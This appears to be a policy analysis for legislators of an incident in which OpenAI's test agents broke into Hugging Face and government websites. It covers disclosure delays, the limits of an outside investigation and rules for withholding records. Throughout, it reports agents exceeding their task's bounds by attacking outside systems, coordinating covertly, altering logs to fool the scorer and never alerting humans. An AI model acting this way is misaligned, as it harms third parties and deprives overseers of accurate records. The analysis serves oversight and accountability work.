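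The "OpenAI staff knew" column helps separate failures of monitoring, where the company took a long time to learn of an event, from questions of candour, where it knew but took a long time to disclose. The column is mostly empty for the cases that outsiders or other governments brought to light. Where it is filled, OpenAI's speed of disclosure varied. The company told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took about three months to tell the public about a message board that its own staff had seen in May.

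Outsiders may be able to work out by when someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki. The researchers who found it noticed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, and the date of the first visit would show that someone at the company knew by then. Willison also notes that the agents' activity dropped to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down. If it did, someone knew about the wiki in June. But the test may have just ended, and another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI's record of why that run stopped would show which explanation is correct.

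### Three explanations for a late fact

A company may publish a fact late because it had not yet discovered it, because it knew but thought the matter minor, or because it knew the fact was important and held it back. These can look identical from outside. They should leave different records, though:

- If the company had not discovered the fact, its first ticket, message or log search on the subject will date from shortly before the disclosure.
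- If staff judged the matter minor, there should be a severity rating or a note from the time, with a name on it. The company should also have treated similar events the same way.
- If the company held the fact back, there may be drafts from which someone removed it, or earlier notices to a regulator or customer.

An intermediate possibility is that one team knows about a problem but never tells the people who write the disclosures. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation when it said that its incident-response leaders did not know about the early message board. That is plausible for early July, but it can't explain why the 21 July notice left out the later board, which responders had disabled the day before. OpenAI may have wanted to understand the board before describing it. Drafts of the notice would show whether anyone proposed including it.

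It is hard to believe that OpenAI had not discovered the wiki activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before the researchers published, and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of the incident. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment, unlike the Hugging Face breach. This version of the "minor" explanation is somewhat plausible, since OpenAI had no regular process for publishing such cases. But members of Congress had asked in August how often its models had crossed their boundaries,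 and OpenAI gave no number in its reply of 31 August. If the anonymous sources are right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki activity when it wrote that reply.

OpenAI also filed an incident report about the wiki with European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The filing date is worth requesting. A filing before 4 September would show that OpenAI considered the episode serious enough to report to a regulator while saying nothing in public, but a later filing would prove very little. The date would also help answer a question from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU (Fortune, 2026).

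OpenAI attributes its delay in the Medicare and US government cases to the size of its review. Sam Altman wrote on 25 September that the company had not worked as fast as it would like because it had to search huge activity logs and then work with the affected organisations, and that it was prioritising by severity. A break-in at an Australian government health website ought to rank near the top of such a list, so OpenAI either found it late or rated it too low. The date when a log search first turned up the site would show which of these happened. That date also affects how to read OpenAI's update of 28 July, 40 days after the Medicare breach, which said the company had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face break-in.

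OpenAI held the Medicare case back from the public for a short time. If it told the Australian government on 10 September, it already knew about the breach when it published its six case reports on 16 September, none of which covered it. OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as giving the agency time to fix the weakness the agent had used. The Australian government could confirm whether the agency asked for a delay, which would support that explanation.

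It is quite plausible that OpenAI knew about the activity on the SEC and Census websites but judged it minor. OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research, and that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident, so the "dozens" of notices aren't a count of breaches. However, Transluce had given OpenAI new details about agents' activity on government websites, and both went public on the same day. Transluce should know when it first contacted OpenAI. If the agencies received their notices before that date, OpenAI's own review was probably working. If they received them afterwards, outsiders may have prompted the disclosure.

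## Reading an outside investigation done on the developer's terms

Wijk and colleagues wrote the main public account of the incident by people outside OpenAI who read its transcripts. OpenAI has cited this account to Congress in place of the logs, so legislators need to know how far they can rely on it. It is strong evidence of what the agents on the main message board did between 7 and 13 July, but it offers little or no evidence on most other matters, including how OpenAI handled the early warnings. Most of these gaps result from the agreed list of questions, and fewer from the redactions, which drew much of the criticism.

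### The terms

The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment apart from the $400,000 of computing credits, in line with METR's usual policy. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had no access to the internal research model, but they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

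The agreement covered seven questions. Six resemble questions METR had suggested in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the design of the test.

| Question | Answer in brief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | Almost entirely the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's word on the purpose of the research model |
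| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with a rule on how to solve them | A description, not the text |
| What was the sequence of key actions? | A detailed chronology from 7 July | Very little from before 7 July |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted information about the scorer | AI classifications with little human checking |
| Did agents try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks | Skilful concealment could have escaped notice |
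| Did agents collaborate? | Yes, on a very large scale | Some messages on other channels are missing |
| Did the test design contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible | No experiments on the main model |

METR's earlier post also covered three topics missing from the agreement: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues don't say who wanted to leave these out. The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

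Some of the smaller exclusions matter too. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model, but the investigators could not look into whether the model might influence later products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

Several of the answers depend on OpenAI's word, and the investigators mark these with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested". OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that the investigators had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no way to obtain a separate copy to compare. A legislator who quotes one of these statements should attribute it to OpenAI, not METR.

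### How the evidence grew

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

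On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader datasets, but said they were willing to go ahead without them if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much the 285 transcripts left out. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three, and OpenAI found six after a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

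By then the investigators had submitted a second draft warning that they could be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. From the extra data, they learned for the first time that agents had succeeded in altering some records of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report published after the second visit would have given readers a milder picture.

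The investigators' best leverage was probably their willingness to publish the limitation. OpenAI could either hand over the missing transcripts or let readers learn that the report covered less than a third of the activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for checking the estimate and confirming an unflattering number.

This history partly answers Blumenthal's (2026) question about whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. OpenAI did not take up their broad proposal of 3 August. On 14 August it agreed to provide most, but not all, of what they asked for in a revised proposal. Wijk and colleagues say the final set of transcripts was still narrower than the one they first proposed. A committee could ask for both proposals and compare them with what OpenAI supplied to see which data the investigators wanted and did not get.

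### One week or eighteen days

Blumenthal, relying on The New York Times, put the period at one week, while Casar (2026) gave the full 18 days covered by the agreement. Blumenthal's figure is nearly right for the evidence, since virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. For the 11 days before that, the investigators mention only one transcript, which OpenAI shared at their request.

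The confusion is understandable, because Wijk and colleagues described 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI "defined as in-scope" in a short summary published a day after the report. The full report is more authoritative because it gives the longer dates and OpenAI's reasons for them. The safest wording is that OpenAI set an 18-day scope and nearly all the evidence came from the last seven days.

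OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the shared internal service that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. The investigators could not check the start date, because establishing whether agents had gained such control earlier was out of scope.

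These dates are reasonable for a study of the July attack alone, but they exclude the message boards of May and early June, agents' earlier use of exposed Hugging Face credentials, and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also stopped the investigators from reporting on some material they already had. The message-board data ran to 19 July, but the investigators ended their charts at 13 July because later data was out of scope. A later end date would have required more transcripts, but OpenAI had already handed over the messages.

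### What 1,300 transcripts can support

Many readers will want to turn the findings into rates. Suppose a reader finds no case of some behaviour in *n* transcripts drawn at random. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the reader can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 1,300 transcripts, the bound is about 0.23%. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, as METR's president told senators, no more than about 23 of them would have behaved that way, at the same level of confidence.

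OpenAI found most of the 1,300 transcripts by searching for text that indicated use of the main message board. It had picked the earlier 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. The transcripts were therefore not a random sample of the agents launched, and an agent that neither used the board nor showed signs of the break-in had almost no chance of being included. The 0.23% bound doesn't apply to agents outside the set. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, about 8,700 are missing, and every one of them could have done something that never appears in the other 1,300.

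The same problem affects the positive findings. The investigators found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the agents that OpenAI's searches picked out. The share of all agents could be much lower. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents and none outside that set altered anything, it would be about 1%.

For the agents on the board, however, the set of transcripts is nearly complete. During the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 random messages and traced 99 of them to an agent whose transcript they had. (The rows in their breakdown add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They conclude that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best guess, but one miss in 100 is compatible with a missing share of up to 4.7% at 95% confidence. Many transcripts also lack some activity, so the investigators put the share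 they could read at a bit over 90%.

Casar writes that not one of the agents alerted a human, and this claim is well supported for the agents on the board. The investigators searched all of those agents' transcripts for such alerts and found between three and six agents that considered raising the alarm, none of which did. But the evidence doesn't support extending the claim to the thousands of agents whose transcripts the investigators never saw.

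A count of zero also depends on how reliably the behaviour is noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and if it spotted only half of the cases, the bound in the random-sample example would double to 0.46%. The investigators know that it missed some. Its search for altered records overlooked those of the agent that had started the main message board. They ran 12 such searches over the full set and had little time to read the results of three.

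The model's errors may also be biased. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive, and a second copy asked to review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. They worry that their account is too charitable about the agents' motives and exaggerates how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They did not catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

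Some statements in the report are based on far fewer than 1,300 transcripts. The investigators write that they saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they searched only between 10 and 30 transcripts for this, apparently drawn at random from the earlier 285. Finding no cases among 30 transcripts is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%, and finding none among 10 with a rate of about 26%. Their broader point, that agents often recognised they were out of bounds, is much better supported because they give many direct quotations.

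The finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer is also less certain than it appears in the summary. It relies heavily on 100 agents that joined the attack during a single hour. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for around 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. "Mainly" is probably still right, but a legislator should not say that the agents had no interest in stealing answers.

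The chronology is more reliable. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are usually accurate enough to compare with Hugging Face's records. If the timing of one action matters, it is worth asking OpenAI for the exact time, as the investigators did for 20 actions.

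### What the redaction statement covers

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other information that was not already public. It commented on drafts four times and redacted material in at least three of those rounds.

OpenAI usually cited intellectual property as its reason, including for the limit of thirty raw excerpts. The investigators chose which thirty to use. They put their paraphrases of other excerpts in curly brackets and marked any part that was unclear to them. Most of the paraphrases are probably adequate, but readers can't check the tone or the exact wording. The investigators left one excerpt out because it was not among the thirty and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase.

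At the top of the report is a redaction statement, in which the investigators tell readers whether the redactions removed anything that matters. They write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful, because the people making the statement had seen the text before OpenAI edited it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it, they could not honestly have written that sentence. But it is narrower than it first appears:

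- It doesn't cover redactions that the investigators point out in the text. These can be important. For example, they note that OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model, and they do not say that this was immaterial.
- "Our conclusions" means the answers to the seven questions. If a draft had included a remark about what OpenAI's managers knew in June, OpenAI could have removed it without making the statement false.
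- It applies only to what OpenAI took out of the report. It doesn't cover records that OpenAI never showed to the investigators.
- It doesn't cover changes of emphasis. OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the investigators edited the structure, clarity and tone of the report in response.

The investigators sometimes vouch for a redaction. In a section about the crashes and resets of agents' computing environments, they say the missing details were not material to understanding the incident. Elsewhere, the reader has to trust them. They first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board, then lowered their estimate of the lost activity to 3–4%. The difference matters little, but outsiders can't check the revision because OpenAI redacted the reasons the first figure was too high.

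Hawley's complaint about redacted details of the main model, which MeriTalk quotes, does not contradict this statement even if he meant the investigators' report. Details of the model's training could matter a great deal to a senator who wants to know why this happened, but not to the conclusions of investigators who had agreed not to study that question.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have blocked a less favourable statement about the redactions. If it could, the statement would be much less useful to readers. Wijk and colleagues write that they tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction, and that the statement is meant to let readers know if they failed to agree. They do not say whether OpenAI could veto the statement. The written agreement, which Hawley has requested, should show whether it could.

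### Ranking the limits

The table ranks five limits by how much they restrict what a reader may conclude. The order of the last three is debatable.

| Rank | Limit | What a reader cannot conclude | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope | Whether OpenAI responded properly, or how common such incidents are | An investigation of staff decisions and of other incidents |
| 2 | Sampling, and reading by AI | How often all the agents launched misbehaved | A random sample that includes agents outside the board, with more human reading |
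| 3 | No access to the main model | What caused the behaviour | Supervised experiments on the model |
| 4 | Dependence on OpenAI for future access | Whether the investigators held back | The agreement, the drafts and OpenAI's comments |
| 5 | Redaction | How OpenAI trained the model, and some exact quantities | The private report |

The limits on scope come first because better evidence would not have made up for them. Even if the investigators had read every transcript OpenAI holds, they would not have been allowed to assess why the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

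Sampling would rank lower for a reader who cares only about the agents on the message board, but it matters more to legislators, who tend to ask how often such incidents happen. A modest random sample would help a great deal. If OpenAI supplied 300 random transcripts from agents that never used the board, and careful readers found no serious misbehaviour, the rate of serious misbehaviour among such agents would very likely be below 1%.

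Hawley objected strongly to the lack of access to the main model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it" after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can currently rerun the test with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still misbehave. The investigators' explanation of how the test contributed is convincing, though it comes from reading transcripts, not from an experiment. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. Testing that would require access to the model or its training records.

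Still, the missing access limited the investigators less than Hawley implies. They had the model's raw reasoning from over a thousand runs, and most of the other experiments they might have wanted to run were out of scope. OpenAI describes the model as encrypted and restricted, not deleted, so Congress could ask what it would take to allow supervised tests.

Redaction ranks last because the investigators saw the original text and the removals they point out mostly concern the model's training, quantities and technical details. A reader who doubts the investigators' judgement of what was important has reason to rank it higher.

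### Whether it was independent

Wijk and colleagues call their work an independent investigation, but several critics have objected to its terms. Casar wrote that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. According to CyberScoop, Hawley said they had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. The investigators list the same gaps themselves.

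Some critics argue that no report is independent if the company under investigation can edit it, and they have a point. OpenAI decided whom to invite, which dates were in scope, what data to provide and which non-public facts to remove. It can also decline to invite the same people next time. But the investigators took no fee, reached their own conclusions and published a long list of reasons to doubt them. "Outside investigation" is a better description than Blumenthal's term, "independent audit", because an auditor would normally expect to choose which records to examine.

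The free credits seem a fairly minor concern. They paid for reading OpenAI's transcripts, so they were closer to equipment than to income. It is more worrying that the credits were for OpenAI's own models, one of which had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not explain whether they could have used another developer's model. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse also interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without the filters. A less cooperative developer could have slowed the work considerably without formally refusing anything.

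The influence of wanting future access is harder to judge. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They add that they stand by their substantive claims. It was honest to disclose this, but readers can't tell which passages it affected. It seems more likely to have softened the tone than to have changed the counts. The statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" probably deserves little weight, and the numbers, many of which are embarrassing for OpenAI, probably deserve more.

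OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating with an investigation it had no duty to allow. It widened the investigators' access twice, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made its researchers available during a very busy period. Publishing only its own report would have been easier. But this cooperation doesn't make the evidence any more complete, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can stop doing so when the findings become uncomfortable.

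Accepting the terms seems to have been the better choice for the investigators, mainly because they were so open about the limits. If they had refused, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI for nearly everything about the agents' reasoning. But accepting also allowed OpenAI to cite their work to Congress when it declined to release the logs. The arrangement would have been worse if they had published a summary without the sections on method.

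Legislators have also occasionally read too much into the report. Casar writes that agents tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection", but the investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed interested in hiding from people. Blumenthal writes that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort, but Wijk and colleagues describe these sacrifices as risky experiments to gather information for other agents. Such mistakes give a company an easy way to dismiss an otherwise well-founded letter.

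## Deciding what may be withheld, and from whom

OpenAI usually cited intellectual property when redacting the outside investigators' report. The redactions were the same for every reader of the public version, including rival developers and US senators. But a reason that justifies withholding something from rivals may not justify withholding it from a Senate committee. Anyone seeking a withheld record should therefore ask whom its release would harm, and which readers could see it without causing that harm.

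### Grounds for secrecy

A developer could reasonably give any of seven grounds.

| Ground | Who would suffer, and how | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw | Anyone running the software, because attackers could use the flaw | Once a fix is out and users have had time to install it |
| Third parties' data | The people or companies that own the data | For credentials, once their owner revokes them; for personal data, perhaps never |
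| Trade secrets | The developer, which would lose an advantage over rivals | Once rivals know the secret or it is obsolete |
| Raw reasoning | The developer, because rivals could train their own models on it | As newer models overtake the one that wrote it |
| Methods others could copy | Future victims of people or agents who use the same methods | Once defences against them are common |
| Pending litigation | The developer, if the record helps its opponents; occasionally the fairness of a trial | When the case ends |
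| National security | The public, if a hostile state learns of a weakness or capability | On a date that an official outside the company sets |

The strongest reason to withhold information is to prevent harm to people outside the company. A developer could do more damage than the original incident by publishing a working attack on common software. Wijk and colleagues left out some of OpenAI's search terms because the terms mentioned outside services not publicly connected to the incident. That was considerate, since those services may still have been securing their systems. This reason for withholding them no longer applies once each service knows what happened and has had time to respond.

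The July agents based some of their beliefs about the scorer on the published research paper about ExploitGym, so a detailed public account of how they cheated might help later agents do the same. A general account is usually enough for legislators.

The developer itself bears any loss from disclosing a trade secret. That loss can be real, but the developer also has reason to apply the label too broadly, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a redacted number was valuable to rivals or merely embarrassing.

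Pending litigation is probably the weakest ground for withholding a record that already exists. OpenAI can reasonably keep its lawyers' advice private, but the alerts and staff tickets of June and July are evidence of what happened, whether or not anybody sues. If publishing them might prejudice a trial, a committee can read them in confidence until the trial is over.

National security is a plausible reason to withhold some details of a model that can break into real companies' computer systems, but outsiders cannot easily judge when it applies. A developer is badly placed to decide which details to withhold, because it may not know what would help a hostile state and it benefits commercially from secrecy.

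### Who needs to know

The reasons to disclose details also differ for each reader. Companies whose systems the agents reached need to know quickly which accounts the agents used, when, and what they took, so that they can change credentials and look for damage. Hugging Face had good records of its own, but a smaller company might depend entirely on the developer for this information.

Other developers need to know what kind of failure to look for. Anthropic, for example, found its own three break-ins only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's first disclosure.

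Legislators need to know how often AI safety incidents happen, and why, so they can judge whether new rules are needed. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is voluntary (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

Hawley argued more broadly that the American people "deserve to know the details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The public has a weak claim to some technical details, but a stronger claim to know that someone other than OpenAI has checked the redactions, because OpenAI was redacting a report about its own conduct. Even an honest company would find it hard to judge whether an embarrassing fact also needs to be kept secret.

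### Air accident investigation

For air accidents, US law gives most of these decisions to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone can request the records the NTSB receives, unless an exception applies.

One exception covers recordings of the crew's conversation in the cockpit. The law bars the safety board from publishing the recording but requires it to publish any part of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The board must release those parts at the public hearing or, if there isn't one, when it releases most of the other factual reports. Another provision of the U.S. Code allows a court to admit the unpublished parts as evidence only under seal.

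The rules for cockpit recordings are a useful model for raw reasoning, which is also a candid record made before and during an accident. The safety board has to publish every part it considers relevant, whereas OpenAI allowed thirty raw excerpts regardless of how many were relevant. The analogy doesn't extend to the reason for secrecy, since the limits on cockpit recordings presumably protect the crew and their families, while OpenAI's objection is commercial.

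The law's treatment of trade secrets is closer to OpenAI's case. The safety board may disclose a trade secret at the request of another federal agency that needs it for official use or a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or to a court whose order keeps it confidential. It may also disclose one to the public to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. If the same rule covered AI incidents, Casar could not have obtained trade secrets by writing as an individual member, but a committee could have.

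A company can object to the disclosure of its secrets, but the safety board decides. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the company must mark each page that it thinks contains a secret, and the board gives it at least ten days' notice before disclosing any secret. The board may disclose a secret when necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause.

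A manufacturer or airline can join an investigation as a "party", since investigators often need its expertise. The conditions are strict:

- It must send technical staff, preferably people who had no direct involvement in the accident. It may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
- It must promptly hand over what it learns, including the findings of any internal review.
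- It may not release information from the investigation before the safety board does, unless the investigator in charge approves.
- It can lose its place if it withholds information.

Parties to an NTSB investigation participate directly only in the fact-finding. They may propose conclusions, but the NTSB does its own analysis. Their representatives certify that they are not participating to prepare for litigation, although the NTSB accepts that the facts may later be used in court. This seems a better way to deal with litigation than withholding the facts from investigators.

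OpenAI's role was nearly the reverse, since it controlled the evidence and could edit the investigators' report. A party agreement would have been an improvement, but the ban on early releases would be dangerous in AI cases. An airliner crash is obvious, but the victims of an AI break-in may not know it happened, so a developer must be free to warn them immediately. The safety board can also subpoena evidence, enter accident sites and decide how to test what it finds, powers that METR and Redwood Research lacked.

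### The securities rule

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents takes a different approach, treating the existence of an incident separately from its technical details. A company that files public reports with the SEC must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would see the incident's impact. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it can leave out technical information about its response or weaknesses if disclosing it would interfere with fixing the problem.

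Several commenters wanted companies to be allowed to delay disclosure until they had contained the incident. The SEC refused, because the required disclosure doesn't include the kind of detail an attacker could exploit. It accepted that the news might tip off an attacker, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk. It also pointed to evidence that late disclosure leads to mispriced shares, which employees or the attackers can profit from by trading before the news comes out.

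A company can delay disclosure on national security grounds only if the Attorney General notifies the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. According to the National Law Review, the delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances, a final one of up to 60. The maximum is therefore 120 days. The first period runs from the normal deadline, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* explains.

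Critics of the rule think it forces companies to disclose incidents too soon. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* argues that companies should generally keep an incident quiet until they have contained it and closed off the attackers' way in. According to the National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down*, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Congress had intended incident reports to the government to be confidential. These objections are strongest for a company still fighting an intruder and much weaker for a developer whose own agents carried out the attack, since the developer can usually shut the agents down before it publishes anything.

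The rule would have made little difference to OpenAI's first notice in July, which came only a day after the company identified its agents as the likely attackers. A short notice about material impact would probably also have left out the early alerts and the message boards.

The rule is also a poor guide to which incidents matter for safety. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and does no damage, legislators could learn a great deal from the incident, but investors might not care. The reporting deadline also runs only from when the company itself decides that an incident is material. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so the rule doesn't bind it as it binds a listed company.

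The SEC may narrow its disclosure requirements. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked for comments by April 2026 on how to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. His review does not cover the form companies use to report incidents, so it is unclear whether the incident rule will change.

### A procedure for each withheld item

Both practices take some decisions away from the company. The safety board decides which of the crew's words are relevant, and the Attorney General decides whether national security justifies a delay. A committee that is negotiating with a developer has no comparable official to turn to, but it can ask the developer to take four steps for each item it wants to withhold:

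1. **Name the harm.** "Intellectual property" is too vague. The developer should say who would lose what, and how a reader could cause the loss.
2. **Set an expiry.** This can be an event, such as the release of a fix, but it needs a latest date in case the event never happens. Air accident law does this for records of foreign investigations, which the safety board must release when the other country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.
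3. **Choose the widest group of readers who could see the item safely.**
4. **Publish a description of what is missing.** It should give the type of information, the reason, the expiry and who may read the original.

The possible audiences for a report, roughly from widest to narrowest, are the public, the affected party, a government agency, a committee in closed session (without press or public), and a cleared investigator (an outsider who holds a security clearance or has signed a confidentiality agreement).

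The order isn't strict. A company should be able to see its own stolen data even when no committee needs to, and a committee has more use for a developer's staff tickets than the affected company does. What members learn in a closed session is hard to use in public debate, and voters cannot check the members' conclusions. A committee should get the expiry date in writing before it accepts a closed session.

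The table applies the procedure to five items. The periods are only suggestions, and a developer might have good reasons to propose others.

| Item | Harm | Expiry | Widest safe readers until then | Public description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt and scoring incentives | Later agents could use the scoring details to cheat | When OpenAI retires that version of the test; 12 months at the latest | Public for the prompt and the rules for passing; cleared investigators for the scorer's code | What the code checks, in general terms |
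| Main model's identity | Rivals could learn about product plans or training | When OpenAI releases a related product; 12 months at the latest | Public for its relation to products; an agency or a closed committee session for its training | Which facts about training are missing |
| Quantities removed as intellectual property | Rivals could estimate OpenAI's computing resources | 12 months | Public for ranges; a closed committee session for exact figures | What each number measures |
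| Raw reasoning | Rivals could train on it; some passages may contain credentials or attack methods | 12 months for excerpts; a yearly review for whole transcripts | Public for relevant excerpts; committee staff and cleared investigators for whole transcripts | The number, length and subject of the missing passages |
| An unpatched flaw | Attackers could use it | When users have had time to install a fix; 90 days at the latest, unless an agency extends it | The software's maker, affected parties and an agency | That a flaw exists, and when its maker learned of it |

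The prompt should be the easiest item to release, because it is hard to see what a rival could gain from it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were told to use only one intended flaw in each target and were told they would fail if they used any other approach. But the investigators believe OpenAI's version of the test never checked this. The exact wording matters because the agents went to enormous lengths to get around a check that apparently did not exist. The wording would show how strongly OpenAI stated the rule and whether it told the agents to leave outside systems alone.

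Legislators need to know whether any released product is descended from the main model or was trained on data that model generated. Another internal name for the model would be of little use to them. OpenAI could answer the question about its products with a yes or no, without revealing much about its training methods. The details of those methods are probably a trade secret, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but a weak reason to keep them from an agency or a committee.

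It is hard to see why some quantities were removed. OpenAI cited intellectual property to remove part of the name one agent had chosen for itself, and the investigators put "[big]" in its place. Perhaps the missing part revealed a commercially important number, but readers can't tell. Giving a range would often solve the problem. If OpenAI wrote that it had launched between 10,000 and 30,000 agents, rivals would learn little and outsiders could still work out rough rates. The figure METR's president gave senators, if it is the right one, is no longer secret.

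The risk of releasing raw reasoning depends on how much is released. A rival could use the 1,300 transcripts to train its own model to imitate how a stronger one works through hard tasks, but the seventy or so excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public report would be nearly useless for that purpose. This risk therefore justifies withholding the transcripts but not the excerpts, unless a particular passage reveals something else sensitive.

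OpenAI could make a better argument, that publishing chains of thought might make them less informative to investigators. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If embarrassing passages regularly appeared in the news, developers would be tempted to train their models to write more presentable reasoning. This is a serious concern, but OpenAI accepted some of this risk when it approved thirty excerpts, several of them very embarrassing. A committee could reduce the risk by having its staff read whole transcripts on the developer's premises and ask to publish only the passages that support a finding.

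The developer should tell the software's maker about an unpatched flaw immediately, and then tell anyone the agents attacked through it. A committee doesn't need the technical details, and every additional reader could leak them. The committee should ask when the developer told the software's maker, since a long delay would itself be a failure.

If the developer and a committee can't agree on whether to withhold an item, they could let a cleared investigator read it and say whether the public description is fair. This would have helped Casar, who had no way to check whether the public descriptions of the task prompt left out anything important.

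### Whether strict rules discourage openness

Strict disclosure rules could lead developers to share less. Legislators drew much of their criticism from two reports that OpenAI had no duty to publish or permit, and other developers will have noticed. In the footnote about their judgment calls, Wijk and colleagues say that METR considers it important to "reduce or counteract disincentives" for companies that share information voluntarily, and that its work depends on good relationships with those companies.

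US air accident law accepts this argument only in part. Under the U.S. Code, the safety board may not disclose volunteered safety information if it finds that doing so would discourage people from volunteering more. This protection applies only to information unrelated to the board's accident and incident investigations. A similar rule could work for AI. A developer that reports a near miss could keep some confidentiality, but would lose it once its agents had broken into another company.

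Supporters of regulation reply that strict rules can discourage disclosure only while disclosure is voluntary. If the law required developers to report serious incidents and admit investigators, a developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing future access, and investigators could choose their words without worrying about being invited back. Branch argues that voluntary practices cannot substitute for public governance, and Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting incidents and containment failures should be mandatory.

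This reply is convincing for serious incidents, and METR's footnote is some of the best evidence for it. Investigators with a legal right of access would probably have felt less pressure to protect their relationship with the company, although they would still have depended on its staff to explain the data.

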